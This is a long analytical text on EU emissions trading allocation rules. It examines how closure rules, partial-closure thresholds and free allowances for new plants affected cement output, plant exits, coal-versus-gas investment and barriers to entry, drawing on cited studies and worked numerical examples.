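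The critics had a point about steelmaking itself. If Corus kept its allowances after the furnace stopped, it could sell those it no longer needed. At about €14 each, 6.2 million allowances were worth almost €90 million a year, less the value of those used by the remaining activities. An emissions market is supposed to create this incentive to close, but closing helps the climate less if a steelworks outside the EU takes over the production. The plant's managing director told the committee that the main problem was too little demand for its steel at viable prices. That fits the broken contract, but the allowances may still have made closing more attractive. We would need to know the losses Corus expected from running the plant, with and without the cost of carbon, to settle the question.

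### The partial-closure thresholds from 2013

For 2013 to 2020, the EU replaced the national tests with common thresholds that also applied to partly closed plants. A plant's historical activity level was its median yearly output in 2005–2008 or in 2009–2010, whichever was higher. The share of its full free allocation that a plant received each year depended on how its output the year before compared with that level.

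| Output as a share of the historical level | Share of the full allocation received the next year |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent or more | 100 per cent |
| 25 to just under 50 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 10 to just under 25 per cent | 25 per cent |
| Under 10 per cent | None |

The steps made it harder to collect a full allocation for a nearly idle site. But as with the German thresholds of 2004, a plant could now gain or lose many allowances through a small change in output.

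Branger and colleagues illustrate this with a plant that makes clinker, the intermediate product that manufacturers grind into cement. Producing clinker causes most of the industry's emissions. The plant historically made one million tonnes a year, but demand is now enough for only 400,000. At a carbon price of €8, its full allocation is worth €5.8 million, and it would lose half of that, €2.9 million, if it fell short of the 50 per cent threshold. To reach the threshold, it must make another 100,000 tonnes. At 0.8 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of clinker, the extra emissions use up allowances worth €0.64 million. That leaves a gain of €2.26 million, so the plant could lose more than €22 on every extra tonne without being worse off.

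Allocations for 2013 depended on output in 2012, when a deep recession had left many cement plants close to a threshold. Branger and colleagues studied 246 clinker plants in that year. They inferred each plant's output from its registered emissions, which is reasonable because clinker is a uniform product. They then estimated what each plant would have produced without the thresholds, using cement consumption, national income and plant features such as size and coastal location. They repeated the calculation 10,000 times to measure uncertainty.

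In the countries where cement demand had fallen most, plants' output clustered just above the 25 and 50 per cent thresholds. Their estimated output without the rule did not cluster there. Low demand should have reduced the allocations of 50 of the 117 plants in these countries, but only 20 lost allowances. The 117 plants produced 7.2 million tonnes, or 15 per cent, more clinker than they would have without the thresholds. The increase was 28 per cent in Spain and 56 per cent in Greece.

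Across the EU, the excess was 6.4 million tonnes of clinker, about 5 per cent of output, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.3 to 10.2 million. It added about 5.8 million tonnes of CO2 to the industry's emissions. In countries with moderate demand, the estimated change was too small to distinguish from zero.

Cement companies exported some of the extra clinker and put more of it into their own cement, although other ingredients were cheaper and caused fewer emissions. Net clinker exports from the countries with low demand, mainly to Africa and Latin America, rose from 1.9 million tonnes in 2011 to 6.2 million in 2012. In Spain, the share of clinker in cement rose from 76 to 82 per cent in one year. Writing in Global Cement, Sandbag described the same behaviour and argued that free allowances had become a subsidy for exporting carbon-intensive clinker.

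Some companies moved production between their own plants. At one Greek company, a plant rose from 34 to 49 per cent of its historical emissions, which Branger and colleagues count as enough to pass the 50 per cent output threshold. A second plant fell from 77 to 66 per cent without losing any allowances, and a third fell from 11 per cent to zero. So the thresholds did not keep every low-output plant running. A company with several plants may gain more by closing one that receives only a quarter of its allocation and moving the production to another, to lift that plant over a higher threshold.

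The thresholds also cut free allocation by only 4 per cent, according to the published version of the study by Branger and colleagues, while a rule that made allocation a linear function of output would have cut it by 32 per cent. A linear rule has no thresholds for plants to aim for, but it rewards every extra tonne of output, as the earlier profit equation showed.

This is good evidence for the third step of the closure argument. Managers counted free allowances as something to lose, even at a price of only €8, and several confirmed the practice in interviews for an earlier study. The evidence on full closure is weaker, because most of the response came at the 25 and 50 per cent thresholds and the data cover one year of severe recession. The estimates also assume that the allocation rules did not affect the price or consumption of cement. Executives had said they were not passing on carbon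 costs, but that could change at a higher carbon price.

Cement plants will have less to lose by closing. According to Cement Europe's *EU ETS*, a charge on the carbon in imports is gradually replacing the industry's free allocation from 2026.

### When plants closed

If owners delay closing to collect their allowances, closures should bunch at the end of a trading period, when owners have received all their allowances for that period. For example, an owner who closes a plant at the start of 2009, in a period that runs to the end of 2012, gives up four years of allocations.

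Verde, Graf and colleagues (2016), in *Installation entries and exits in the EU ETS industrial sector*, found in data for 2005 to 2013 that industrial plants were significantly more likely to leave the system in the last year of each period, 2007 and 2012. This timing could have other causes, such as the recession in 2012. Verde, Graf and Jong (2019), in *Installation entries and exits in the EU ETS*, therefore estimated the yearly risk of exit from information about the plant, the firm that owned it and the wider economy. They concluded that closure rules had most likely delayed exits, especially in the second period. We would expect the incentive to have a larger effect in that period, since it lasted five years and the first only three.

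This is the most direct evidence on closure, but it concerns the timing of closures. A plant that closes in 2012 instead of 2010 wastes two years of running costs, much less than if the rule kept it open for decades. The registry was also set up to track allowances, and a plant can leave it without shutting down.

In *Carbon Permits, Plant Emissions and Industry Dynamics*, Marchioro examines what happened when plants had fewer allowances to lose by closing. In 2013, the EU began to base free allocations for industry on the emission rates of the cleanest 10 per cent of producers. Marchioro followed 517 French industrial plants from 2005 to 2020, all active until at least 2013, and classed them as harder hit if they lost at least as large a share of their allowances as the median plant in the same line of production.

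In total, 77 plants left the system. The risk of leaving in any given year was about 70 per cent higher in the harder-hit group. For plants whose owners had no other plant, the risk was 2.6 times as high as for similar plants with smaller cuts. Counting only complete shutdowns gave somewhat larger estimates, with the risk about twice as high. The harder-hit plants also reduced their emissions by 10 to 17 per cent more than the others, and Marchioro attributes about a third of the total reduction to plants that closed.

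If owners kept their free allowances after closing a plant, cutting those allowances should not lead them to close it unless they were short of cash or credit. If closing forfeits the allowances, a cut should make closure more likely, because the owner has less to lose. Marchioro's results fit this prediction, but high carbon costs could explain them more simply. A plant could face a large cut because its old allocation had been generous or because it emitted far more per unit of output than the new benchmark. Only cuts made for the second reason predicted which plants would leave. Plants that emit so much per unit of output have high carbon costs whether or not closing forfeits their allowances, so many might have closed under either rule. The closure rule applied to every plant in the sample, so there is no comparison group whose owners could close and keep their allowances.

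## How free allowances for new plants change investment

A new plant receives free allowances for being built, regardless of how much it later produces, so Ellerman treats them as a lump-sum payment for building capacity. They can make it worthwhile to build a plant that expected sales alone would not justify. Where states gave coal plants more allowances than gas plants, the difference could also change which kind of plant investors chose.

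### When a new plant is worth building

To calculate whether a plant is worth building, Ellerman adds the cost of capacity to the earlier profit equation:

profit = pq − C(q, r) − v(rq − eK) − δzK

K is the plant's capacity and z the cost of building one unit of it. The investor has to recover a share δ of that cost every year to cover interest and depreciation. The number of free allowances per unit of capacity is e, here counted per year. The prices p and v are those the investor expects over the plant's life. Profit is at its highest when

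p = ∂C/∂q + vr + (δz − ve) × ∂K/∂q

v = −(1/q) × (∂C/∂r + δK × ∂z/∂r)

The first condition gives the entry price, the lowest average product price at which a new plant covers its costs. Those costs are the running cost of one more unit of output, the cost of the allowances that unit uses, and the yearly charge for the capacity needed to produce it. Free allowances offset part of the capacity charge, so they lower the entry price.

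The second condition determines how far the investor cuts the emission rate, and it does not contain e. Avoiding a tonne of CO2 saves the owner an allowance worth v, however many free allowances the plant receives. The only direct effect of the free allowances is therefore to make firms build more capacity.

### The Danish gas plant

Denmark's promise of 1,710 allowances a year per MW, worth €34,200 at €20 each, shows how large the payment could be. Ellerman assumes that an efficient gas plant cost €600 per kW to build and that its investor had to recover 15 per cent of this every year. That comes to €90,000 per MW, of which the allowances covered 38 per cent. Ellerman concludes in his working paper that they covered almost half, because he puts the annual charge at €75,000.

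If the plant runs 5,000 hours a year, as the Danish government assumed, the capital charge is €18 per MWh and the free allowances are worth €6.84 per MWh, just enough to cover the plant's expected emissions. The table adds a hypothetical €30 per MWh for fuel and other running costs.

| | Average price needed to build the plant | Price needed to run it once built |
|---|---|---|
| No emissions trading | €48.00 | €30.00 |
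| Emissions trading, no free allowances | €54.84 | €36.84 |
| Emissions trading, free allowances for new plants | €48.00 | €36.84 |

With free allowances, the investor needs the same average electricity price as before emissions trading began, but the owner still counts the value of each allowance used when deciding whether to run the plant. If electricity sells for €35 per MWh at night, the plant stands idle when it would have run without emissions trading. New plants therefore still face the carbon price, though Ellerman found confusion about this in both political and academic debate.

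The allowances also differ from a cash grant towards construction because the government issues them year by year. The two would be equivalent only if the investor could sell all the future allowances on the day the plant opened, which was generally impossible.

The 38 per cent figure assumes that the free allowances continue for as long as the investor is recovering the cost of the plant. A plant that opened at the start of 2005 could be sure of them only until the end of 2007. Three years' allowances were worth €102,600 per MW, or 17 per cent of the €600,000 per MW it cost to build the plant. The value of any later allowances depended on what the investor expected from later national plans.

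### Effects on product and allowance prices

Demand for electricity hardly responds to price from one hour to the next, so extra capacity mainly changes which plants run. In a competitive market, plants run in order of running cost, starting with the cheapest, and the most expensive one needed sets the price. A new plant can lower the price in the hours when it displaces a more expensive one. A plant that runs around the clock may do this in most hours of the year, while a plant built for peak demand does so in only a few. Ellerman expects a small fall in the average price.

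Some generators also receive payments for keeping plants on standby. Extra capacity lowers these payments, and Ellerman expects almost the whole effect to fall on them when demand for electricity is nearly fixed. The lost income makes building further plants less attractive.

In industry, where competitors outside the trading system also supply the market, extra European capacity mostly raises Europe's share of production and has little effect on the world price. This increases demand for allowances and raises their price. If a new plant takes business from another European plant, the effect on allowance demand depends on which plant emits more.

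In electricity, the allowance price could rise or fall, as it could under a closure rule. A new gas plant reduces demand for allowances if it replaces an old coal plant, but a subsidised gas plant increases demand if it displaces a planned wind farm.

Neuhoff, Keats Martínez and Sato (2006), in *Allocation, Incentives and Distortions*, estimated these effects for Great Britain. Their model finds the cheapest way to build, run and retire plants to meet a given electricity demand. They held the allowance price at €20 and assumed that new plants would run 60 per cent of the time. New plants received free allowances for 0.35 tonnes per MWh, and this allocation shrank to zero by 2028. The table gives the results for 2005 to 2017.

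| Allocation rules | Average emissions (million tonnes a year) | Average baseload price (per MWh) | Capacity retired over the whole period (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All allowances auctioned | 178 | €43.96 | 10,629 |
| Free allowances for new plants, no closure rule | 170 | €41.81 | 20,597 |
| Closure rule, nothing for new plants | 187 | €43.28 | 3,318 |
| Closure rule and free allowances for new plants | 180 | €41.86 | 3,678 |

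Without a closure rule, free allowances for new plants lowered the electricity price by about €2 per MWh. Investors built more gas plants, almost twice as much old capacity retired, and emissions fell by 8 million tonnes a year. This did not reduce total European emissions, because the unused allowances remained available to others under the cap.

With a closure rule, which most states had, the allowances for new plants still lowered the price and emissions, but they caused only another 360 MW to retire. Firms added new plants while keeping most of the old ones, which is the overcapacity that Ellerman describes. Neuhoff and colleagues call free allocation at a uniform rate an "inefficient capacity payment scheme".

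The simulation does not account for people using more electricity when it gets cheaper. It also holds the allowance price at €20. If many states had subsidised new plants in ways that raised emissions, that price would have risen and pushed the electricity price back up.

### Gas against wind

Free allowances can also lead investors to build the wrong kind of plant. Åhman and colleagues compare a new gas plant with a new wind farm that produces the same amount of electricity, again using average American costs and an allowance price of €18.

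| Cost per MWh | New gas plant | New wind farm |
|---|---|---|
| Cost before allowances | €39 | €41 |
| Allowances used | €7 | €0 |
| Full cost | €46 | €41 |
| Free allocation | €7 | €0 |
| Cost as the investor sees it | €39 | €41 |

If investors pay for all their allowances, wind is €5 per MWh cheaper than gas. If the gas plant receives free allowances for its expected emissions and the wind farm gets none, gas is €2 per MWh cheaper. At 2.85 million MWh a year, choosing gas costs society about €14 million a year more than choosing wind, provided the allowance price reflects the damage from a tonne of CO2.

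Without free allowances, wind becomes cheaper than gas once an allowance costs about €5. With them, the gas plant costs its investor €39 per MWh at any allowance price, because the free allowances offset its carbon cost, as in the choice of which plant to close.

Ellerman's result that free allowances do not weaken the incentive to cut emissions depends on e being the same whichever plant the investor builds. Under a fuel-specific benchmark, which gives more allowances to plants that burn dirtier fuels, e rises with the emission rate r. If the allocation exactly matches expected emissions, eK equals rq, and the carbon term v(rq − eK) is zero for every technology. The investor can then ignore the carbon price when choosing between gas, coal and wind. The price still affects how much the finished plant runs, because by then the allocation is fixed.

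A uniform benchmark avoids the problem only if it also covers plants that emit nothing. If the wind farm received the same €7 per MWh, its cost to the investor would drop to €34 and it would again be cheaper than gas. Both would still receive a subsidy for new capacity, so investors might build too much of both.

### When free allowances favour coal

For power plants, the largest differences in allocation were between coal and gas. Neuhoff and colleagues repeated their British simulation with a benchmark of 0.75 tonnes per MWh for new coal plants and 0.35 for gas. The initial allocation was worth about €79,000 a year per MW of capacity for coal and €37,000 for gas. The results did not change, because coal remained too expensive to build even with the larger subsidy.

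They then raised the gas price to more than €4.9 per million British thermal units, or about €17 per MWh of gas, and stopped the free allocation from shrinking over time. New coal plants became the better investment, and emissions averaged 241 million tonnes a year, compared with 226 million in the run with cheaper gas and no carbon price. Expensive gas itself favours coal, and the published comparison does not include a run with expensive gas and auctioned allowances, so readers cannot tell how much of the increase came from the allocation rule.

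Bartels and Müsgens compared allocation rules in a model of eleven European power markets. Investors in the model added more coal plants under fuel-specific benchmarks than under either a uniform benchmark or an auction, according to *Long-Run Equilibrium Modeling of Alternative Emissions Allowance Allocation Systems* (Schulkin, Hobbs and Pang, 2007).

A binding cap limits extra coal investment through higher prices. As investors build more coal plants, demand for allowances rises until the allowance price makes further coal plants unprofitable, and consumers pay more for electricity. In their model, Schulkin and colleagues found that fuel-specific allocation could even reverse the order in which plants run. The free allowances encouraged firms to build coal plants meant to run most of the time, but at a high enough allowance price, it is cheaper to run gas plants first. The combined loss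 to producers and consumers increased with the share of allowances reserved for new plants.

*Emission Trading Systems and the Optimal Technology Mix* (Zöttl, 2011) finds that when a government cannot withdraw a subsidy from coal for political reasons, it is typically best to give cleaner plants free allowances too, and more per unit of capacity than coal plants receive. Germany and other states that tried to cover each plant's full emissions instead gave more per unit of capacity to coal plants.

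### Germany's new coal plants

In *Implications of announced Phase 2 National Allocation Plans for the EU ETS*, Neuhoff, Åhman and colleagues (November 2006) compared the free allowances that states planned to give new power plants in 2008–2012. For each state, they calculated the allowances for a 200 MW coal plant and a 200 MW gas plant, each running 6,000 hours a year. Germany planned to give the coal plant more than any other state did.

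One reason was that Germany assumed every power plant would run for 7,500 hours a year. At the ceiling of 0.75 allowances per MWh in its 2004 law, the coal plant would receive 1.125 million allowances a year. If it emitted 0.8 tonnes per MWh and ran for 6,000 hours, it would need only 960,000 and could sell the other 165,000.

Neuhoff and colleagues report that subsidies of this size made a new coal plant more profitable with emissions trading than without it. Emissions trading raised the price the plant received for its electricity, and free allowances covered most or all of its emissions.

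Pahle, Fan and Schill (2011), in *How Emission Certificate Allocations Distort Fossil Investments*, modelled investors' choice of new plant under Germany's allocation rules and with its existing power plants. At the start of emissions trading, the expected profits from free allowances covered more than half the capital cost of a new hard coal plant. If Germany had auctioned all allowances, or used a single benchmark based on the best available technology, most investors would have chosen gas.

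A shorter period of free allocation would not have been enough to make investors switch from coal to gas, because coal already had a cost advantage. So the Commission probably did little to steer them towards gas by striking out the 14-year guarantee. The large difference between the coal and gas benchmarks mattered more.

Pahle and colleagues describe a "dash for coal" in which Germany was adding a considerable number of coal plants, and they name free allocation as one of several possible causes. Some of these plants opened too late to receive free allowances. The large plant at Moorburg in Hamburg, for example, began regular operation in 2015, two years after the EU had ended most free allocation for electricity. If its investors expected free allowances when they decided to build, that expectation could have influenced their decision even though it proved wrong.

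We cannot tell how many coal plants investors built because of the rules, since nobody observed the same investors under an auction. The German model is fairly strong evidence that the rules favoured coal, because it used the actual rules, and changing only those rules reversed the choice. It is weaker evidence about any single plant, because its owner may have had different expectations about gas prices or the next national plan.

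### Investors who expect prices to fall

Ellerman leaves one objection open. If free allowances lead firms to build too much, the electricity price will fall. Investors who foresee this may build less, so that much of the overcapacity never appears.

Investors who foresee how other new plants will affect the price build fewer extra plants, but in a competitive market they still build some. Suppose the free allowances lower the entry price for a Danish gas plant from €54.84 to €48 per MWh. If every investor held back, the price would stay near €54.84, and anyone who built a plant would make an unusually high profit. Firms therefore keep building until they expect an average price of about €48. An investor who ignored the effect of other new plants would build too many and lose money.

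It takes more new plants to bring the price down to a given level if old plants close or consumers use more electricity as the price falls. If a few new plants are enough, the overcapacity is small and consumers receive most of the subsidy through lower prices.

Investors in the British simulation look ahead, and the simulation still shows more new building and lower prices. The firms in Zöttl's model also consider future electricity prices when they invest. In that model, free allowances reduce the cost of each unit of new capacity by the allowances' market value, while running costs still include the full carbon price.

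The objection is stronger for companies that already own many plants. Neuhoff and colleagues note that existing utilities were behind most new projects. A utility that sells 30 million MWh a year and builds a 400 MW gas plant in Denmark would receive free allowances worth €13.7 million a year. But if the new plant lowered the average electricity price by only €0.50 per MWh, the utility would lose €15 million a year on its existing sales. A newcomer without other plants would have no such loss, so it would have more reason to build.

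Large firms may build too little capacity to begin with, in order to keep their prices high. Zöttl finds that some free allocation for new capacity can be efficient because it offsets this underinvestment. But a subsidy large enough to eliminate the underinvestment would push the allowance price too high.

Investors may also doubt that the free allowances will last. Neuhoff and colleagues expect electricity prices to fall by much less than the value of the allowances, because firms discount a benefit that depends on future carbon prices and government decisions. This discounting makes both the subsidy and the overcapacity smaller than the Danish calculation suggests.

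*Pollution Permit Systems and Firm Dynamics* (Dardati, 2013) tests the objection in a model where plants open, replace their boilers and close over time. Firms enter until expected profit no longer exceeds the cost of entry, so lower prices discourage building. Dardati fits the model to American power plants in the sulphur dioxide programme, then replaces the American entry and closure rules with European ones.

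The price of electricity fell by 1.5 per cent and output rose by 0.5 per cent. Allowance prices rose by 7.6 per cent, and the average emission rate rose by 3.4 per cent. Output therefore still rises slightly when firms foresee the lower electricity price. Dardati changed both rules together, so these results do not show how much of the effect came from the free allowances for new plants.

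## Whether newcomers who must buy allowances face a barrier to entry

Free allowances for new plants encourage firms to build too much, so a government needs a good reason to give them out. The usual reason is that new plants would otherwise be at a disadvantage, because existing plants got their allowances free. Free allowances do make incumbents richer, but it does not follow that newcomers who have to buy allowances will be unable to compete and so stay out.

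### What counts as a barrier

Schmalensee (2004), in *Sunk Costs and Antitrust Barriers to Entry*, compares the two definitions of a barrier to entry that economists use most. George Stigler defined it as a cost of production that firms seeking to enter an industry must bear but firms already in it do not. Joe Bain considered barriers high if established firms can, in the long run, keep their prices well above the lowest average cost of production and distribution without attracting new competitors.

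Neither definition mentions how rich the incumbent is. One of Schmalensee's models shows why wealth can be irrelevant. Demand is Q = 1 − P, production itself costs nothing, and each entrant must first spend an amount F that it can never recover. N entrants can make a profit alongside one incumbent only if

F < 1/(N + 2)²

A single entrant therefore enters if F is below 1/9, regardless of what the incumbent paid for its plant.

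The claim about wealth therefore does not describe a barrier under either definition. The claim about competition may describe one, depending on what "cost" means in Stigler's definition. If it means cash paid out, newcomers bear a cost that incumbents do not. If it means opportunity cost, which a firm should consider when deciding whether to produce or close, both bear it. This section uses Stigler's definition with opportunity cost and checks the result against Bain's.

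### Why an allowance costs both sides the same

The economists' argument that newcomers face no barrier has four premises:

1. An incumbent that uses a free allowance gives up the price it could have sold it for.
2. A newcomer can buy an allowance at that same price.
3. The incumbent keeps its free allowances whatever it produces, and even if it closes.
4. Firms maximise profit, and newcomers can raise money on the same terms as incumbents.

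If all four conditions hold, each tonne of emissions costs the incumbent and the newcomer the same. Free allowances make the incumbent richer but do not help it undercut the newcomer, for the same reason that a fixed allocation drops out of the profit equation.

*Innovation effects of tradable emission allowance schemes* (Gagelmann, 2006) makes the argument by comparing an old plant with a new one. The numbers here are from the coal plant and the Danish gas plant in the earlier examples. At an allowance price of €30, the old coal plant costs €60 per MWh to run, half of it for allowances. The new gas plant costs €58.26 per MWh, of which €48 is for building and running it and €10.26 is for allowances.

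Suppose electricity sells for €59. If the coal plant generates its usual 100 MWh, it takes in €5,900, spends €3,000 on running costs and buys ten allowances for €300, on top of the 90 it received free. That leaves €2,600. The owner would do better to close the plant and sell all 90 allowances for €2,700. The gas plant can then take over the output at a profit of €74 after buying every allowance it needs. The coal plant's owner is €2,700 a year richer than if the government had auctioned the allowances, but still loses the customers to the gas plant.

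At an allowance price of €20, power from the incumbent's coal plant would cost €50 per MWh and power from the newcomer's gas plant €54.84. The newcomer would stay out because its plant was more expensive, even if the incumbent had paid for every allowance.

The argument fails if the incumbent ignores opportunity cost. Gagelmann mentions state-owned companies that keep plants open to protect jobs, and electricity utilities whose regulated prices follow average cost. If a regulator made the coal plant charge its average cost and counted the free allowances as costing nothing, the plant's price would be €33 per MWh. The gas plant could not match that price, so free allocation would keep it out even though replacing the coal plant would be cheaper for society.

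### Expensive capital and uncertain prices

An incumbent with yearly income from allowances may borrow more cheaply than a newcomer. Gagelmann's test for a barrier is whether the newcomer's extra financing cost exceeds its advantage in production cost. The Danish plant cost €600,000 per MW to build and runs 5,000 hours a year, so each additional percentage point of interest adds €1.20 per MWh. The Danish plant's advantage over the coal plant is €1.74 per MWh, so a newcomer paying 1.5 points more interest than the example assumes would lose it.

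The objection is serious where the difference in costs is small. But a newcomer needs capital mainly for its plant, and it would need that capital under any allocation rule. Allowances are easier to finance. Under the EU's 2003 directive, an operator had until 30 April of the following year to surrender them, so it could sell a year's electricity before it had to buy them. If the newcomer's bank insisted that it buy them a year ahead, interest at 10 per cent would add about €1 per MWh.

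A related worry is that incumbents could spend their allowance income on a price war. Gagelmann argues that extra wealth is not enough to win one, because a newcomer with a better plant could raise money to survive it. The threat works only against firms that cannot borrow, so it might deter a small local company but would matter little to a large foreign utility.

Newcomers also face the risk that allowance prices will rise after they have built. McAfee and Mialon (2004), in *Barriers to Entry in Antitrust Analysis*, propose a broader definition for competition policy, under which a cost can be a barrier if it delays entry and so leaves society worse off. They argue that uncertainty and unrecoverable investment can together delay entry, because a firm that waits may learn something useful before investing. By that definition, a volatile allowance price could be a barrier. But newcomers would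 face the same volatility if the government auctioned every allowance, so the incumbents' free allocation is not the main cause. Free allocation does give the incumbents' cash flow some protection.

A new entrant reserve is a poor remedy for these problems because it subsidizes new plants regardless of who owns them. Most new power projects in the EU belonged to existing utilities, so much of the help was available to firms that did not need it. Gagelmann points out that large firms can even gain more than small ones. Unlike a company with one plant, a company with several can build a new one, collect its free allowances, and cut production at an old one only as far as it can without losing that plant's allowances. Loan guarantees for small firms would deal with expensive capital more directly.

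### The American reserve for new power producers

Newcomers also need someone willing to sell them allowances. In the American sulphur dioxide programme, nearly all allowances went free to existing power plants and those already under construction. According to *Auction Design and the Market for Sulfur Dioxide Emissions* (Joskow, Schmalensee and Bailey, 1996), independent power producers and utilities in fast-growing states feared that established utilities would refuse to sell, because of irrational hoarding or because state regulators might discourage trading.

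The Bush administration's original bill did not address this concern, but Congress added two safeguards to the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments. The law, now in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to withhold 2.8 per cent of existing plants' allowances each year and sell them.

Most of the withheld allowances went to annual auctions, which began in March 1993. Anyone could bid, and the EPA could not set a minimum price. It had 90 days to pass the proceeds to the plants from which it had withheld the allowances. The auctions therefore gave newcomers a place to buy allowances but left the value of those allowances with the incumbents, whereas an EU new entrant reserve gave newcomers the value as well.

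The second safeguard was a direct sale at a fixed price of $1,500 per allowance, adjusted for inflation since 1990. The EPA offered 25,000 allowances a year from 1993, for use seven years later, and was to offer another 25,000 for immediate use from 2000. Independent producers had priority and could get a written guarantee of supply before they built. To qualify, a producer had to offer $750 per allowance to every owner of a plant listed in the law and receive no acceptance within 180 days. It also had to keep trying to buy allowances elsewhere.

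These prices made sense as insurance. Forecasters expected allowances to cost $250 to $350 in the first phase of the programme, from 1995 to 1999, and $500 to $700 after that. An owner who refused $750 would probably have been hoarding, or at least betting on a much higher price. The guarantee was open only to plants financed by loans that lenders could recover from the project alone. Such lenders care a great deal about the worst case, and the guarantee capped what allowances could cost.

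EPA's *Acid Rain Program; Elimination of Direct Sale Program and IPP Written Guarantee* (1996) records that the agency had sold no allowances at the fixed price of $1,500 since the direct sale opened in June 1993, and had received no applications for a guarantee. The law required the EPA to end the sale if buyers took less than 20 per cent of the allowances on offer over two consecutive years. The EPA did so in 1996 and moved the allowances into the auctions. Producers had no reason to pay $1,500 because they could find plenty of allowances on the private market for far less, about $80 by mid-1996.

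The market was thin at first. The first two trades reported in the press, in 1992, were at $265 and $300. At the first auction, in March 1993, allowances that plants could use from 1995 cleared at $131, and later private trades that year ranged from $178 to $205. A newcomer could not easily have known what an allowance was worth. Joskow and his co-authors show that this changed during 1994. By the end of that year, three brokers' price indices were almost identical, and the auctions of 1995 and 1996 cleared at virtually the same prices as private trades. By March 1996, about 6.7 million allowances had been traded privately, all but 0.3 million of them after March 1994, and another 0.8 million had been sold at auction.

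This is good evidence that a market can become liquid even when incumbents receive nearly all the allowances. New plants did not need allowances until 2000, so the market had several years to develop before a shortage could have kept them out. The auctions may have helped it develop faster, because they accounted for almost half of all trading up to March 1994 and gave buyers and sellers a visible price.

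It was also an easy test for newcomers. Allowances turned out much cheaper than forecast, and a new plant that burned natural gas, which contains very little sulphur, hardly needed any. By contrast, a gas plant in the EU system has to buy allowances for every MWh. The EPA still holds the auctions. It scheduled the thirty-fourth for 31 March 2026 and describes them as a public source of allowances for new utilities that received none (EPA, 2026).

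### Hoarding to raise rivals' costs

An incumbent might also refuse to sell allowances as a deliberate strategy, to drive up their price and so raise its competitors' costs. Gagelmann notes that this is more likely when a few firms account for most of the emissions in a trading system. Hoarding is also easier when firms can save unused allowances for later years, because they don't lose them.

Hoarding allowances would have been expensive in the EU system. One per cent of the 2.2 billion tonnes of yearly emissions is 22 million allowances, worth €440 million at €20 each. A German firm that held them past the end of the first period would have lost the whole amount, because Germany cancelled leftover allowances. If the firm could have carried them over, it would have lost only the return on the money, about €22 million a year at 5 per cent interest, and risked a fall in the price.

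Hoarding would also hurt the incumbent if its plants emitted more than the newcomer's. If hoarding raised the allowance price by €10, the old coal plant would cost €10 more per MWh to run, and the new gas plant only €3.42 more. If coal plants set the electricity price, the newcomer would be €6.58 per MWh better off. The incumbent's remaining free allowances would gain value, but it could still lose the market to the newcomer.

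Hoarding is therefore a weak threat to clean newcomers in a large market. It becomes more plausible if a handful of holders can refuse to sell to a rival, which might happen under a compute cap with only a few large developers.

### When incumbents lose their allowances by closing

The equal-cost argument is weakest at its third premise, because most EU states cancelled the allowances of plants that closed. Under that rule, an incumbent receives free allowances for continuing to operate, while a newcomer must buy its own.

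Åhman and colleagues also compare the old coal plant from their example with the new gas plant and the new wind farm. If the coal plant's owner keeps the allowances after closing, coal costs €48 per MWh, against €46 for gas and €41 for wind, so either newcomer can replace it. If closing forfeits the allowances, coal costs its owner only €28, which is €13 less than wind.

The closure rule creates a barrier to entry under Stigler's definition, because it offsets the incumbent's allowance costs while the newcomer bears the full cost of its plant. It also matters for prices, since at any electricity price between €28 and €41 the coal plant's owner would keep it open and nobody would build the wind farm. The newcomers' complaint in Europe was therefore partly justified, but the cause was the closure condition on the incumbents' allowances. Letting incumbents keep their allowances permanently would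 have been a larger gift but would have harmed competition less.

In the published 2016 version of Dardati's model of American power plants, plants stay open 3.6 years longer on average under European-style rules than under American ones, though this figure too combines the effects of the closure rule and free allowances for new plants.

### An industry divided into two classes

If newcomers never receive free allowances and incumbents keep theirs indefinitely, the industry will eventually be divided between owners who receive a valuable yearly income and owners who don't. Åhman and colleagues doubt that this division could last politically, even if every newcomer could compete.

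The owners' unequal wealth need not affect who runs the plants. A newcomer could buy an old plant together with its allowances, but would gain no advantage from them because the seller would charge for their value. The expectation that the government will eventually give newcomers free allowances does affect investment. If it adds recent plants to the free allocation every five years, for example, Gagelmann expects owners to hurry to open new plants just before the cutoff date. If it allocates by past emissions, they also have a reason to build dirtier plants.

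The division between incumbents and newcomers can last for decades, as it did in the American sulphur dioxide programme, where allocation continued to depend on the fuel that plants burned in the 1980s. But the programme's allowances were worth far less in total than those in the EU system, so newcomers had less reason to resent the division.

### What the entry data can show

There appears to be no empirical study of whether having to buy allowances kept new firms out of industries in the EU system. Verde and colleagues found that exits of industrial plants clearly outnumbered entries between 2005 and 2013. But they explain in their 2019 study that researchers cannot systematically identify from the EU registry which entries represent new production capacity.

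A later dataset has the same problem. *EU ETS Installation Entries and Exits* (Raude, Mazzarano and Borghesi, 2024) counts 177 entries in 2011, 1,449 in 2012 and 1,951 in 2013. The jump coincided with the EU's decision to include aviation and then more industrial sectors. The official entry date is missing for more than 90 per cent of installations, so the dataset usually uses the first year of reported emissions instead. It classifies installations by whether they entered under the system's original rules, because a new country joined or because a new sector was added. A factory built in 2010 in one of the original sectors would count as part of the initial coverage, along with one built in 1970.

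Better dates alone would not show whether having to buy allowances keeps new firms out, because the registry lists plants rather than firms. Every state also had a free reserve, which leaves little variation to compare. Sweden is the most promising case because it excluded most new power plants from its reserve, but any comparison would have to separate the effect of that rule from other differences between Swedish and other electricity markets.

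The nearest substitute is a simulation by Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan, *Pollution Permits and the Evolution of Market Structure*, which uses two decades of data on American cement plants to model how firms decide to enter, invest and leave. It compares auctions, grandfathering and allocations that firms can influence by their later behaviour, and finds that the industry's structure can develop quite differently depending on the method. Each cement market has few producers, so the assumption that no firm can influence prices is less realistic there than in a large electricity market. For the EU system, arguments about whether buying allowances creates a barrier to entry still rest on theory.

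## Rules that treat entry and closure alike

Withdrawing allowances from closed plants puts newcomers at a disadvantage, and giving free allowances to new plants helps them. Most EU states did both, so the two distortions might have offset each other. According to Åhman and colleagues, for that to happen, the allowances a state withdraws from a closing plant would have to be worth as much per MWh as those it gives to a new one, whatever technology either plant uses.

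### One benchmark for coal, gas and wind

Their example with an allowance price of €18 shows how demanding this condition is. If new wind farms get the same €7 per MWh award as new gas plants, wind is again cheaper than new gas, at €34 per MWh against €39. But the old coal plant stays open because it costs its owner only €28 per MWh. Closing it would forfeit allowances worth €20 per MWh, while a replacement would receive only €7.

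Raising the award for new plants to €20 per MWh would create a different error. Wind would cost its investor €21 and new gas €26, so both could replace the coal plant. But new gas would also replace the existing gas plant, which costs its owner €32 after subtracting the €10 that closing it would forfeit. The existing gas plant is €4 cheaper than the new one when both pay for all their allowances.

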